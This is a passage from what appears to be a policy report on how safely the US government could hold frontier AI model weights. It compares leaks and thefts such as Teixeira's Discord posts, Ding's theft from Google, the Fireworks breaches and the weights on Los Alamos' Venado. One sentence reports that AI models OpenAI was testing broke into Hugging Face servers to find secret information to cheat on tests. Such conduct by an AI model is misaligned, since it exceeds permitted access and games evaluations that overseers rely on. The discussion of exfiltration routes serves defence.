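Officials took more than a year to notice the leak, but they arrested Teixeira within days of acknowledging it. As with Vault 7, they discovered the leak only because the material became public. If the people in Teixeira's groups hadn't shared the pictures elsewhere, he might have continued leaking for much longer.

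Shortly before his arrest, Teixeira destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and urged his online acquaintances to do the same. In March 2024 he pleaded guilty to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison on 12 November 2024, the date given in DW's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in jail* (2024). In March 2025 he pleaded guilty before a military judge to obstructing justice. He received a dishonourable discharge but no more time in custody, according to West Hawaii Today's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to military obstruction charges* (2025).

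Good Morning America reported that his federal plea agreement also required him to answer the government's questions and return any sensitive material he still had. Other people had made copies that he could not return, and the authorities struggled to track where those had gone.

### Four warnings inside the unit

Teixeira's colleagues noticed his behavior long before the public learned of the leak. The inspector general's report, which the Air Force released on 11 December 2023, describes as many as four occasions when they saw him reading or discussing intelligence he had no need to know. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* and C4ISRNET both describe the sequence of events.

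| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing compartmented Top Secret intelligence | Told a supervisor, who made no written record |
| 15 September 2022 | Teixeira copying intelligence onto a Post-it note | Told him to shred the note and stop such research; wrote a memo; did not tell security officials |
| 25 October 2022 | Teixeira asking detailed questions at a briefing, and trying to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote a memo; did not tell security officials |
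| 30 January 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo; gave security officials a played-down account |

Nobody read the Post-it note or checked that Teixeira had shredded it. Security officials inquired no further after the January report because what they heard sounded minor. Teixeira was still posting at the time.

According to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023), three members of the unit knew of all four incidents. They deliberately did not report everything because they feared that security officials would "overreact". The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was posting the material online, but they did know that he kept looking for intelligence after they had ordered him to stop.

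Their fear is understandable, since a young colleague could lose his clearance and his job if they reported him for what might be curiosity. But it means a security office known for harshness will receive fewer reports. An organisation guarding model weights could make the first step after a report small and automatic, such as suspending the person's access for a few days while someone reads the logs. Colleagues might report more readily if they expected a short suspension rather than the end of a career, though having to cover extra shifts for suspended teammates might discourage them.

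The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have led officials to restrict Teixeira's access and shortened the leak "by several months". Shortening a leak helps when someone leaks documents a few at a time. But Teixeira had already been posting for about five months by the first recorded incident. If he had been copying a model's weights, a report that late could only have helped to identify him.

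All four warnings came from people who happened to see or hear him. Software should also have had a good chance of catching him. Snowden's downloads blended into his ordinary work, but a workstation technician has no obvious reason to run hundreds of searches for intelligence. An alert that compared people's searches with their jobs could have identified him, and concern for his career would not have stopped it. The alert would also have flagged many searches made out of harmless curiosity, so someone would have had to follow up the results.

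At sentencing, Talwani told Teixeira that it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported in *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

### Why a technician could read so much

Under the need-to-know rule, Teixeira's clearance alone should not have let him read these documents, but the inspector general found that the rule had broken down in the unit. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* lists among the causes inconsistent definitions of need to know and a habit of equating it with access to a classified system. A technician needs an account on a system to repair it, but people at Otis took the account as a sign that its holder was entitled to read what was there.

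The unit's leaders had themselves encouraged the support squadron, including Teixeira, to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that the technicians would see why keeping the classified networks running mattered. The inspector general judged this practice, which the unit called "know your why", improper because the briefings gave technicians more highly classified information than they needed and made it harder for anyone to question what a colleague was reading. The October incident took place at one of these briefings.

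People who repair computers may do it better if they know what the computers are for, but a general explanation would have told them that without showing them the intelligence itself. Similarly, a technician at an AI computing site can understand why a model matters without being able to open the file.

Teixeira worked the night shift on a crew of three, with no one else in the Top Secret facility and no rules governing what they could print. Their main job was to keep the heating, ventilation and air conditioning working and to answer the phones, according to CBS News.

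A simple printing control could have logged every print job under the user's name, held documents above a certain classification until a second person released them, or blocked printing for people whose work never required it. Any of these would have made it harder for Teixeira to take out the printouts he photographed, but he could still have carried out the information for his typed notes in his head or on a scrap of paper.

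No rule required the three people on shift to check each other's printing, and two of them could be busy elsewhere while the third printed, so their presence also did not amount to a two-person rule.

The inspector general also found that the wing's commanders did not adequately inspect the areas under their command, that many airmen had not completed their training in intelligence oversight, and that supervisors reported violations inconsistently. The inspector general nevertheless described the wing's oversight programme as "compliant but lacking". The CIA found something similar when it examined its own hacking-tools network, and in both places the people in charge could have passed a check of their paperwork.

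The unit also never received the negative findings from Teixeira's clearance investigation. Similarly, the CIA's doubts about Snowden did not reach the NSA in 2009. An investigator who clears someone despite finding a problem has made a judgement about risk, and the supervisor who will see that person every day is best placed to act on that risk.

The leak happened even though the government had Snowden's case to learn from. But the reforms after Snowden were mostly the NSA's, and Teixeira worked at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. Government networks delivered intelligence from secret sources to his building, so he could read it without getting past the NSA's two-person controls. When people at many sites can open the same secret, a thief can choose the site with the weakest security, or may happen to work there.

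### What the Air Force and the Pentagon changed

Beginning in September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. The measures ranged from removal from their posts to non-judicial punishment, which commanders can impose without a court-martial. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. The Air Force had already taken Teixeira's group off its intelligence mission after identifying him, and other units were still doing that work in December.

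Punishing supervisors who stayed silent may lead future supervisors to speak up, which would offset some of the fear of overreaction. But suspending a whole unit's mission could discourage reporting, because it gives everyone in the unit a reason to hope that a colleague's odd behaviour means nothing.

Within 30 days of the leak, the Air Force held a security stand-down, in which its members reviewed their procedures, attended training and answered a survey about how they handled information. By December it said that it had also:

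- improved the enforcement of need to know for both electronic and paper documents;
- issued more guidance on physical protection for buildings and systems;
- clarified who must report worrying behaviour;
- required a proper handover in the personnel security systems when someone moves to a new post.

The handover is meant to close a gap that Snowden's case exposed a decade earlier. The first item matters most for model weights, but the Air Force's statement is vague about it. "Enforcement" might mean software that refuses to open documents that a user's job does not require, or just more reminders. Reminders had little effect on Teixeira, who received two direct orders to stop.

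In mid-2023 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered changes across the Defense Department, including a central office to oversee user activity monitoring and plans for equipment to detect electronic devices in secure rooms. The monitoring suits this case better, since it could compare a technician's searches with the needs of his job. Device detectors usually pick up radio signals from phones. They would miss a folded printout and probably also an ordinary USB drive, which is the more likely way to carry out a model's weights.

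These accounts of progress come from the military itself. The NSA also reported good progress after Snowden's leaks, but auditors then found much of the work unfinished. A list of reforms is stronger evidence once an inspector has visited the bases and tested the controls on printing.

### Paper, terabytes and a Post-it note

Nobody could steal a frontier model by Teixeira's methods. One terabyte is about 64 million Word pages by the CIA's conversion, and someone typing 60 words a minute would need more than 6,000 years to copy that much. The size of the weights protects them very well against a person with a printer and a phone, but the Discord leak provides little evidence about how often such a person would find a way to take more data.

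Some of the secrets that protect weights are tiny, though. A common kind of encryption key, 256 bits long, can be written in 64 characters and would fit on the Post-it note that nobody at Otis read. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights could use that key to decrypt them. The layout of the network and an administrator's password are just as easy to carry out. An agency can keep its keys in hardware that never displays them, but it has to treat the keys as carefully as the weights from the start.

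The stronger parallel is with Teixeira's job. A computing site that holds weights runs day and night and needs people to maintain the cooling and cables and deal with faulty machines. Some of them will be junior, and some will work at night when no managers are there. If their accounts or rack keys also let them reach the decrypted weights, they have the kind of standing access that Teixeira had, and they can copy the weights to a portable drive much as he printed documents.

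The remedy is to let technicians maintain a machine without being able to read what is on it. A technician can replace a cooling fan without a login, and can test a repaired server before anyone loads the model onto it. The site can block the USB ports and have someone from another team present whenever a rack is open. This separation is easier for weights than it was for intelligence reports. Many analysts need to read the reports, but most work with a model, as Nevo noted, does not require the file itself.

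AI developers also depend on technicians, who often work for another company that owns the data centre. Moving weights to a government site would therefore not create this risk, but it might change how managers see it. At Otis, managers treated a security clearance, which was supposed to be the first check on a person, as a reason not to make further checks. A private company without a clearance system cannot make quite that mistake, though it can still trust its own staff too much.

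## Frontier model weights on Los Alamos computers

Since 2025 the US government has had the weights of an advanced AI model on its Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. This is the closest real example of the government having custody of model weights. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons. A contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. OpenAI supplied the model and kept its own copy of the weights.

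### How the weights reached Venado

OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to "deploy" one of its reasoning models on Venado. Researchers at Los Alamos would share it with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

Los Alamos National Laboratory said at the time that it would install OpenAI's models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, so "deploy" meant more than connecting to OpenAI's servers. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to the classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 on its own NVIDIA chips. A computer has to load a model's weights to run it, so the weights must have been on Venado, although neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's August statement mentions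 them.

The only detailed account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. It reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. Carrying the weights by hand was a sensible precaution, because hackers could have tried to intercept an internet transfer, and the transfer might have left a forgotten copy on a server along the way.

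It is unclear whether Venado was already on the classified network when the briefcases arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory described the move as under way in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, published on 8 May 2025. By late August, it said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and says researchers used the system for a wide range of science before then. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent about three months on a less protected network.

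Moving Venado to a classified network cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using the machine. The laboratory accepted this so that Venado could work on nuclear weapons research. The weights therefore gained the network's protection mainly because of the data around them. The secrets at OPM also depended on the surrounding network for their security, but that network left them exposed.

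### Who can reach the file, and what remains unknown

Researchers at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. This does not by itself let them copy the weights. Presumably only the administrators who maintain Venado and its storage, and perhaps engineers from OpenAI or Microsoft, could do that. Nobody has published how many people have this access.

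In December 2025, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed that the company had deployed reasoning models on Venado. Venado was still in use in August 2026, when Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) listed it first among the laboratory's strengths. The fact sheet does not identify the model Venado runs.

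The value of stealing weights from Los Alamos depends heavily on which model is there. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. If Chinese developers are seven to eight months behind the American frontier, as IAPS estimates, they should have had models of similar ability by about the end of that year and would gain little from stealing o3 now. If OpenAI has since sent a newer model, that model could be far more valuable to them.

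Several other facts that would help in judging the risk are not public:

- whether the laboratory encrypts the stored weights, and who holds the keys;
- whether Venado's hardware keeps administrators away from the decrypted copy;
- how many backups exist, and what happened to the drives in the briefcases;
- whether OpenAI can inspect the security or require the laboratory to delete the weights;
- whether anyone has tested the system by trying to smuggle the weights out.

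Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since describing the defences would help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from placing Venado on RAND's scale. For SL5, RAND asks for an isolated, classified network, among other things, and the CIA's DevLAN was also isolated and classified.

Los Alamos may soon have more machines that could hold frontier weights. In July, NNSA (2026) set out plans for two more supercomputers there, Mission and Vision. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Each would need a copy of the weights to run a frontier model, and a copy used for open science would probably have weaker protection than one on a weapons network.

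The laboratory also wants to build its own "frontier-class" models using its data, including results from weapons tests. A thief might be able to extract nuclear secrets from such a model as well as use its abilities. The government would have to guard the weights whatever its security record, because no private developer would hold them.

### Using a model without holding its weights

Unlike Los Alamos, most agencies that use frontier models send requests to a model on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive answers. An official at one of these agencies can leak the model's answers but not the model itself. A hacker who steals the official's login can use the model until somebody cancels the account.

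In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes the service as "cloud-only". OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around the models, including classifiers (programs that check how people are using them). It does not install the models on "edge devices" (computers in the field), which avoids scattering copies and making careless storage more likely. The announcement does not identify the cloud provider or the location of the weights.

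In an earlier example, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company, for use with material classified up to Secret, according to Scientific American. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that Claude is in Amazon's cloud for Top Secret work and that Pentagon staff use it through Palantir's software.

A classified cloud service of this kind still requires another copy of the weights, because classified networks are isolated and the model has to run inside the network it serves. The cloud company holds and guards that copy instead of the agency, and the company's administrators may be able to access it. Whether this counts as government custody depends on how much control the government has over the servers, which the public descriptions do not make clear.

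The developer may also be unable to monitor its model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had told a federal appeals court it can neither see what happens to its models nor shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them. The company had a motive to stress this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military operations. But if the description is right, Anthropic probably could not detect someone copying the weights and would have to rely on the cloud company or the government to tell it. OpenAI's safety software lets it see more of how people use its models, but software that checks requests and answers would not necessarily detect an administrator copying a file.

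The court case began after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and in March it told its offices to stop using Anthropic's products within 180 days. A judge blocked one designation in August, but the company was still fighting another in a different court, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 3 September a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what happened to the Claude weights in the classified cloud. When an agency stops using a model, someone has to delete the weights and every backup, and a developer that can't see into the system would have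 to trust that this was done.

### The SharePoint intrusion of July 2025

On 18 July 2025, about two months after OpenAI delivered the weights, hackers began breaking into Energy Department systems, including some at NNSA. They used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The department said the hackers had affected "a very small number of systems". Bloomberg's source did not know of them taking any sensitive or classified information. No public report has connected the intrusion to Venado.

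The hackers were exploiting the flaw at hundreds of organisations. Microsoft linked the campaign to three groups in China and said two of them worked for the state. In October the trade publication CSO reported that foreign hackers had also used SharePoint flaws to enter the network of NNSA's plant in Kansas City, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish that the hackers had reached anything classified.

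NNSA could not have prevented the July intrusion just by patching promptly. Microsoft had issued a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete, and the hackers found a way around it. The flaw affected only copies of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers, and the department credited its limited losses partly to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud version. In this case, the government was safer where a company ran the software for it. But in 2023, Chinese hackers broke into State Department email accounts hosted in Microsoft's cloud.

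If the classified networks were untouched, as the public accounts suggest, then their separation from NNSA's ordinary networks worked. This is better evidence that the government could keep model weights safe than anything in the OPM breach.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that isolated weapons networks can still be attacked, and that AI work at the laboratories often involves less restricted systems where people prepare data or share it with partners. As the laboratories harden their own networks, hackers have more reason to attack a partner with weaker security. For model weights, these easier targets would include any computer that stored the file on its way to the classified machine.

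CSIS also sees a possible benefit in putting commercial AI next to nuclear research. The US government might mistake an attempt to steal a model for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate more harshly, and that prospect might deter foreign states. The July intrusion is some evidence against relying on this deterrent, since the hackers entered a nuclear weapons agency anyway. However, they may have been attacking every vulnerable server they could find. Mistaking model theft for nuclear spying could also start a dangerous crisis.

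### The laboratories' record with weapons designs

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In 1993 and 1994 Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons software there, moved design files from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one and copied them onto tapes. The FBI did not discover this until 1999. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, but the government never showed that he had given the files to anyone. In 2000, two hard drives containing weapons data disappeared from a vault and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the laboratory stopped most of its work to look for two missing computer disks, which investigators later concluded had never existed. In 2006, police responding to a drugs call found classified documents and a USB drive in the home of a former contract worker.

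Lee's case most closely resembles a theft of weights from Venado. He had permission to use the laboratory's classified computers and moved large files off them, and about five years passed before anyone understood what he had done. The phantom disks of 2004 are also relevant because a laboratory with an unreliable inventory cannot tell whether a backup of a model is missing.

Despite these failures, the government has long worked to protect weapons designs. Since 1946, federal law has treated nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has classified it. The Energy Department has its own clearances for this information and divides weapons data into categories that need separate approval. After the losses at Los Alamos, it pushed the laboratories towards classified workstations with no removable storage, which would have made it harder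 for Lee to copy files onto his tapes.

No loss on the scale of Lee's has come to light at the laboratories since. That is a better record than the NSA's or the CIA's over the same period, though a theft could have gone undetected. In 1999 American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained secret information about several US warheads by spying, but they could not determine how much.

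The laboratory keeps some nuclear data that is too sensitive for an accessible network in a library of magnetic tapes, which Gary Grider, its director of high-performance computing, showed to Vox's reporter. Backup copies of a model's weights could be stored the same way, but the working copy has to stay loaded on Venado's chips while researchers at three laboratories are using it. Grider said he was surprised how quickly they had come to depend on the model.

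## Thefts and intrusions at AI developers and defence contractors

The risk that a government copy adds depends partly on how well the developer guards the original. AI developers have also lost secrets, as have defence companies that hold secrets for the government. These companies publish much less about their failures than federal agencies do, which makes their security harder to judge.

### What developers say they can withstand

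Anthropic has made the most specific claim about protecting its weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying its ASL-3 security standard, which aims to protect weights from criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most of its own employees. Anthropic does not claim that the standard would stop a determined state. Shortly before the release, it also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders, including employees with standing access to the systems that process the weights.

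On RAND's scale, these measures meet most of SL3, the level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, but they don't fully cover insiders like Snowden or Schulte. Some of the measures go further than SL3. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, so a file of several terabytes would take a long time to get out. RAND asks for limits of that kind, built into hardware, only at SL4. Judging by its own description, Anthropic nearly met the standard for a hardened developer in 2025.

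Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with a biological attack or with hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 looks low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because SL2 does not address insiders. The levels are also only recommendations, so an outsider can't infer from them how secure Google's systems are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the security controls it expects for dangerous models but does not place them on RAND's scale.

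When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5. So the company with the most detailed security claims accepts that a leading state could probably steal its weights if it made that a top priority.

All of this information comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders rarely get to inspect an AI developer the way auditors inspected the NSA and then publish what they find.

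Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on China that the American companies are often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He added that their business models often rely on giving a huge number of people access to their technology. He counted Google's parent company among the developers, but "upstart" describes it poorly, since Chinese hackers had already stolen from Google in 2009.

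Lohn also raised a problem with how RAND measures security. Defenders use several layers of security and accept that any one of them may fail, and RAND's higher levels add more layers. An AI system that probes continually and learns where the holes are could find a way through all of them. In April, Lohn thought AI's boost to Chinese hacking was still more hypothetical than real. If he is right about the layers, a network that merited an SL3 rating in 2024 may merit a lower one now, whether a company or an agency runs it.

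### No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts for an international group of governments, identified no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. A year later, this still seems true of the leading developers' own models. Hackers reached some unfinished weights in October 2026, but at a smaller company that runs models for others.

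RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, and neither involved a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its model to researchers who applied for it, and somebody posted it online about a week after the release. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. In both cases, the developer had deliberately given the leaked copy to somebody else. This is a small sample, and neither company was guarding its model as a dangerous secret, but the leaks fit RAND's warning about extra copies better than the idea of hackers breaking into the developer's servers.

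The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that no model weights have been stolen, and the law does little to strengthen that evidence. California's SB 53, one of the few laws on the subject, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service might therefore have no duty under that law to report it.

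Spies may also have had little reason to steal weights until recently. Lohn argued that American companies wanted the most capable model at any cost, whereas Chinese developers wanted cheap models that were good enough for many uses and that anyone could download. The Chinese government also distrusted foreign AI enough to block American services.

China could also benefit from American models more easily through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused Chinese companies or other actors in China of doing this. Distillation produces an imperfect imitation, but it requires only accounts with the service, and better protection of the weights does not prevent it.

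Lohn thought the motives for theft were growing. The best models give their owner an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had also kept Mythos off the open market, so the Chinese government could not buy an account to test it. And the companies that use such models to look for software flaws had a backlog of thousands still unrepaired, which a spy might want even more than the model. A clean record up to 2025 may therefore be weak evidence that the same defences will hold now, because attackers may not have tried very hard before.

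### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would help someone build the machines that train and run frontier models, but they did not include a model's weights.

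Ding did not need to hack anything. The indictment says he copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

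Google discovered the uploads at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after they began. According to the indictment, it looked through Ding's network history only after learning that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own company. While Ding was in China, a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work.

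The theft at Google went unnoticed for nineteen months, longer than Snowden's, and in both cases the first clear warning came from something the thief did in public. Unlike the NSA and the CIA, Google could establish from its records which files had been taken, so the trial could deal with a definite list of 105 documents. The CIA could only guess at the size of its loss.

Ding's lawyers attacked Google's handling of those documents. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Poritz 2026) reports their claims that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the information public. One of the lawyers, Fondo, said of the company's confidentiality ratings, "No one seemed to know what the system was". The defence had a reason to make Google look careless, because the law protects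 a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. The jury convicted Ding anyway. But if the 160,000 figure is even roughly right, Google had nothing like a need-to-know rule for much of this material, though it presumably guards its weights far more closely.

The jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google took a year and a half to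 notice it.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He also fined Ding $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The State Department has since put sanctions on Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

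Schulte and Teixeira received far longer sentences than Ding because they had broken laws on national defence secrets, which cover much more than trade-secret law and carry far heavier punishments in practice. If the government classified a model's weights, an insider who stole them would risk a much longer sentence than Ding's. This is an advantage of government custody, though the government could also get it by changing the law for weights that companies hold. Longer sentences would do little to deter foreign hackers beyond the reach of American courts.

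### Unauthorised use of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Bloomberg reported later that month that a handful of people in a private online group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them had access to Anthropic systems through work for a contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

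These people used the model without permission, but nothing suggests that they obtained the weights. Anthropic could cut off their access once it knew, but it could not have stopped them from using a stolen copy of the weights. The episode still counts against the company, because it had judged Mythos too dangerous to release, and its control over who could use the model failed on the first day because of a supplier. The hackers who breached OPM and the Treasury also got in through suppliers.

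In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find secret information that would help them cheat.

### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI is a start-up that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Hackers broke into its systems twice in October 2026, the second time through another company. Several accounts of the breaches agree on most of the sequence. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes how the hackers got in. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's notices for Chinese readers, and Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows what one customer learned and when.

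| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts |
| 9 October | Its first notice reports access to secrets, such as the keys that programs use to log in, but no sign that hackers reached any models |
| 23–24 October | Hackers break into a cloud provider that hosts its research machines, reach those machines and run a program there; Fireworks detects them on 24 October |
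| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that hackers have reached a small set of its data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that hackers may have reached its customers' data as well |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms exactly which Notion data the hackers reached |
| 9 November | An updated notice discloses that the hackers reached datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers |

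It is unclear which break-in exposed the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, links the "incomplete models" to the first, while Greig links the datasets and other AI data to the second. Which one it was matters because the first would be a case of stolen credentials and the second a failure at a supplier.

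The loss was probably not serious in itself. The weights were unfinished and belonged to only a few customers. Companies such as Notion used Fireworks to run models that anyone can download, so the stolen weights may well have been partly trained versions of public models. The hackers don't seem to have been looking for weights. 杨 describes them as criminals who wanted login tokens for AI services, which they could resell while the victims paid the bills. According to Greig, investigators at Google have found cases where such thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

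Ordinary criminals who were after something else reached weights at a company whose business is running AI models, and this should worry frontier developers. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop criminals of this kind. The unfinished weights are an example of the partly trained versions that RAND says people forget to protect. The second break-in reached research machines at an outside provider. Similarly, the CIA kept its tools on a development network that was less secure than its main one. Since 25 October, Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into the systems its customers use.

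Fireworks detected the second intrusion within about a day, compared with 343 days for OPM. Fireworks then cancelled stolen credentials, removed privileges that staff and programs did not need, and moved some training work to an isolated environment. It took longer to work out what the hackers had reached. The company disclosed the loss of weights 34 days after it discovered the first intrusion and 16 days after it detected the second.

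Customers reacted quickly too. By the morning after the first warning, Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks. A day later it deleted all its data there, and it no longer uses the company to run open-weight models. By contrast, the people whose files OPM held could not take them elsewhere. Even so, the breaches may do Fireworks little financial harm. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, and Claims Journal reported after the breaches that it was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

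### Trenchant and the sale of exploits to a Russian broker

Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and a few close allies. It holds the same kind of secrets that the NSA and the CIA lost, so its record is a fairly direct test of whether a private company protects them better than those agencies did.

In October 2025 Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said that over three years he had taken at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which advertised that its customers included the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put Trenchant's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

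Williams was an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, so he was familiar with vetting and with handling secrets. Trenchant kept its products on an isolated network with restricted access and multi-factor authentication. Court documents say that Williams had "super-user" access to this network and carried the exploits out on a portable hard drive. This is very close to what Snowden did, and Snowden's case had been well known in the industry for 12 years.

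In October 2024 the company learned that one of its products had reached an unauthorised broker. It put Williams in charge of the investigation, and he went on selling exploits into 2025 while suspicion fell on other people. RAND's advice to require two people for sensitive access would have helped, and so would a rule that someone from outside the unit should investigate any leak in which its managers could be suspects.

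Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, took government technology from a private company more crudely, by transferring a conspicuous number of files. He moved more than 3,600 from a research and development company in the Los Angeles area, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California. The stolen technologies included systems to detect nuclear missile launches and to help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

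These cases make it hard to argue that private companies are naturally better at keeping secrets. They also reflect partly on the government, because it often gives its secrets to contractors, and both men took technology that their employers had developed for it. Snowden worked for two contractors, and a contractor runs Los Alamos. If the government took custody of a model's weights, it might well hire a company like L3Harris to look after them.

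### Speed, customers and audits

An AI company has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, since a competitor with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it. A government agency wouldn't lose its income if a model leaked. But if criminals used stolen weights to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the developer, so a company that considered only its own losses would spend too little on security. An agency with a duty to protect the public ought to consider that harm, though OPM's tiny security budget suggests that agencies don't always do so.

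Companies are also in a hurry, because a developer that falls behind may lose its customers, and security measures slow researchers down. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Lohn noted that the code contained a feature meant to poison models that tried to copy Anthropic's, so Chinese readers could now learn about it. The leak contained no weights. It was a mistake in an ordinary software release, and a company that constantly publishes updates has many chances to make one. Government agencies can be hasty too, and the CIA's hackers neglected their own network for similar reasons.

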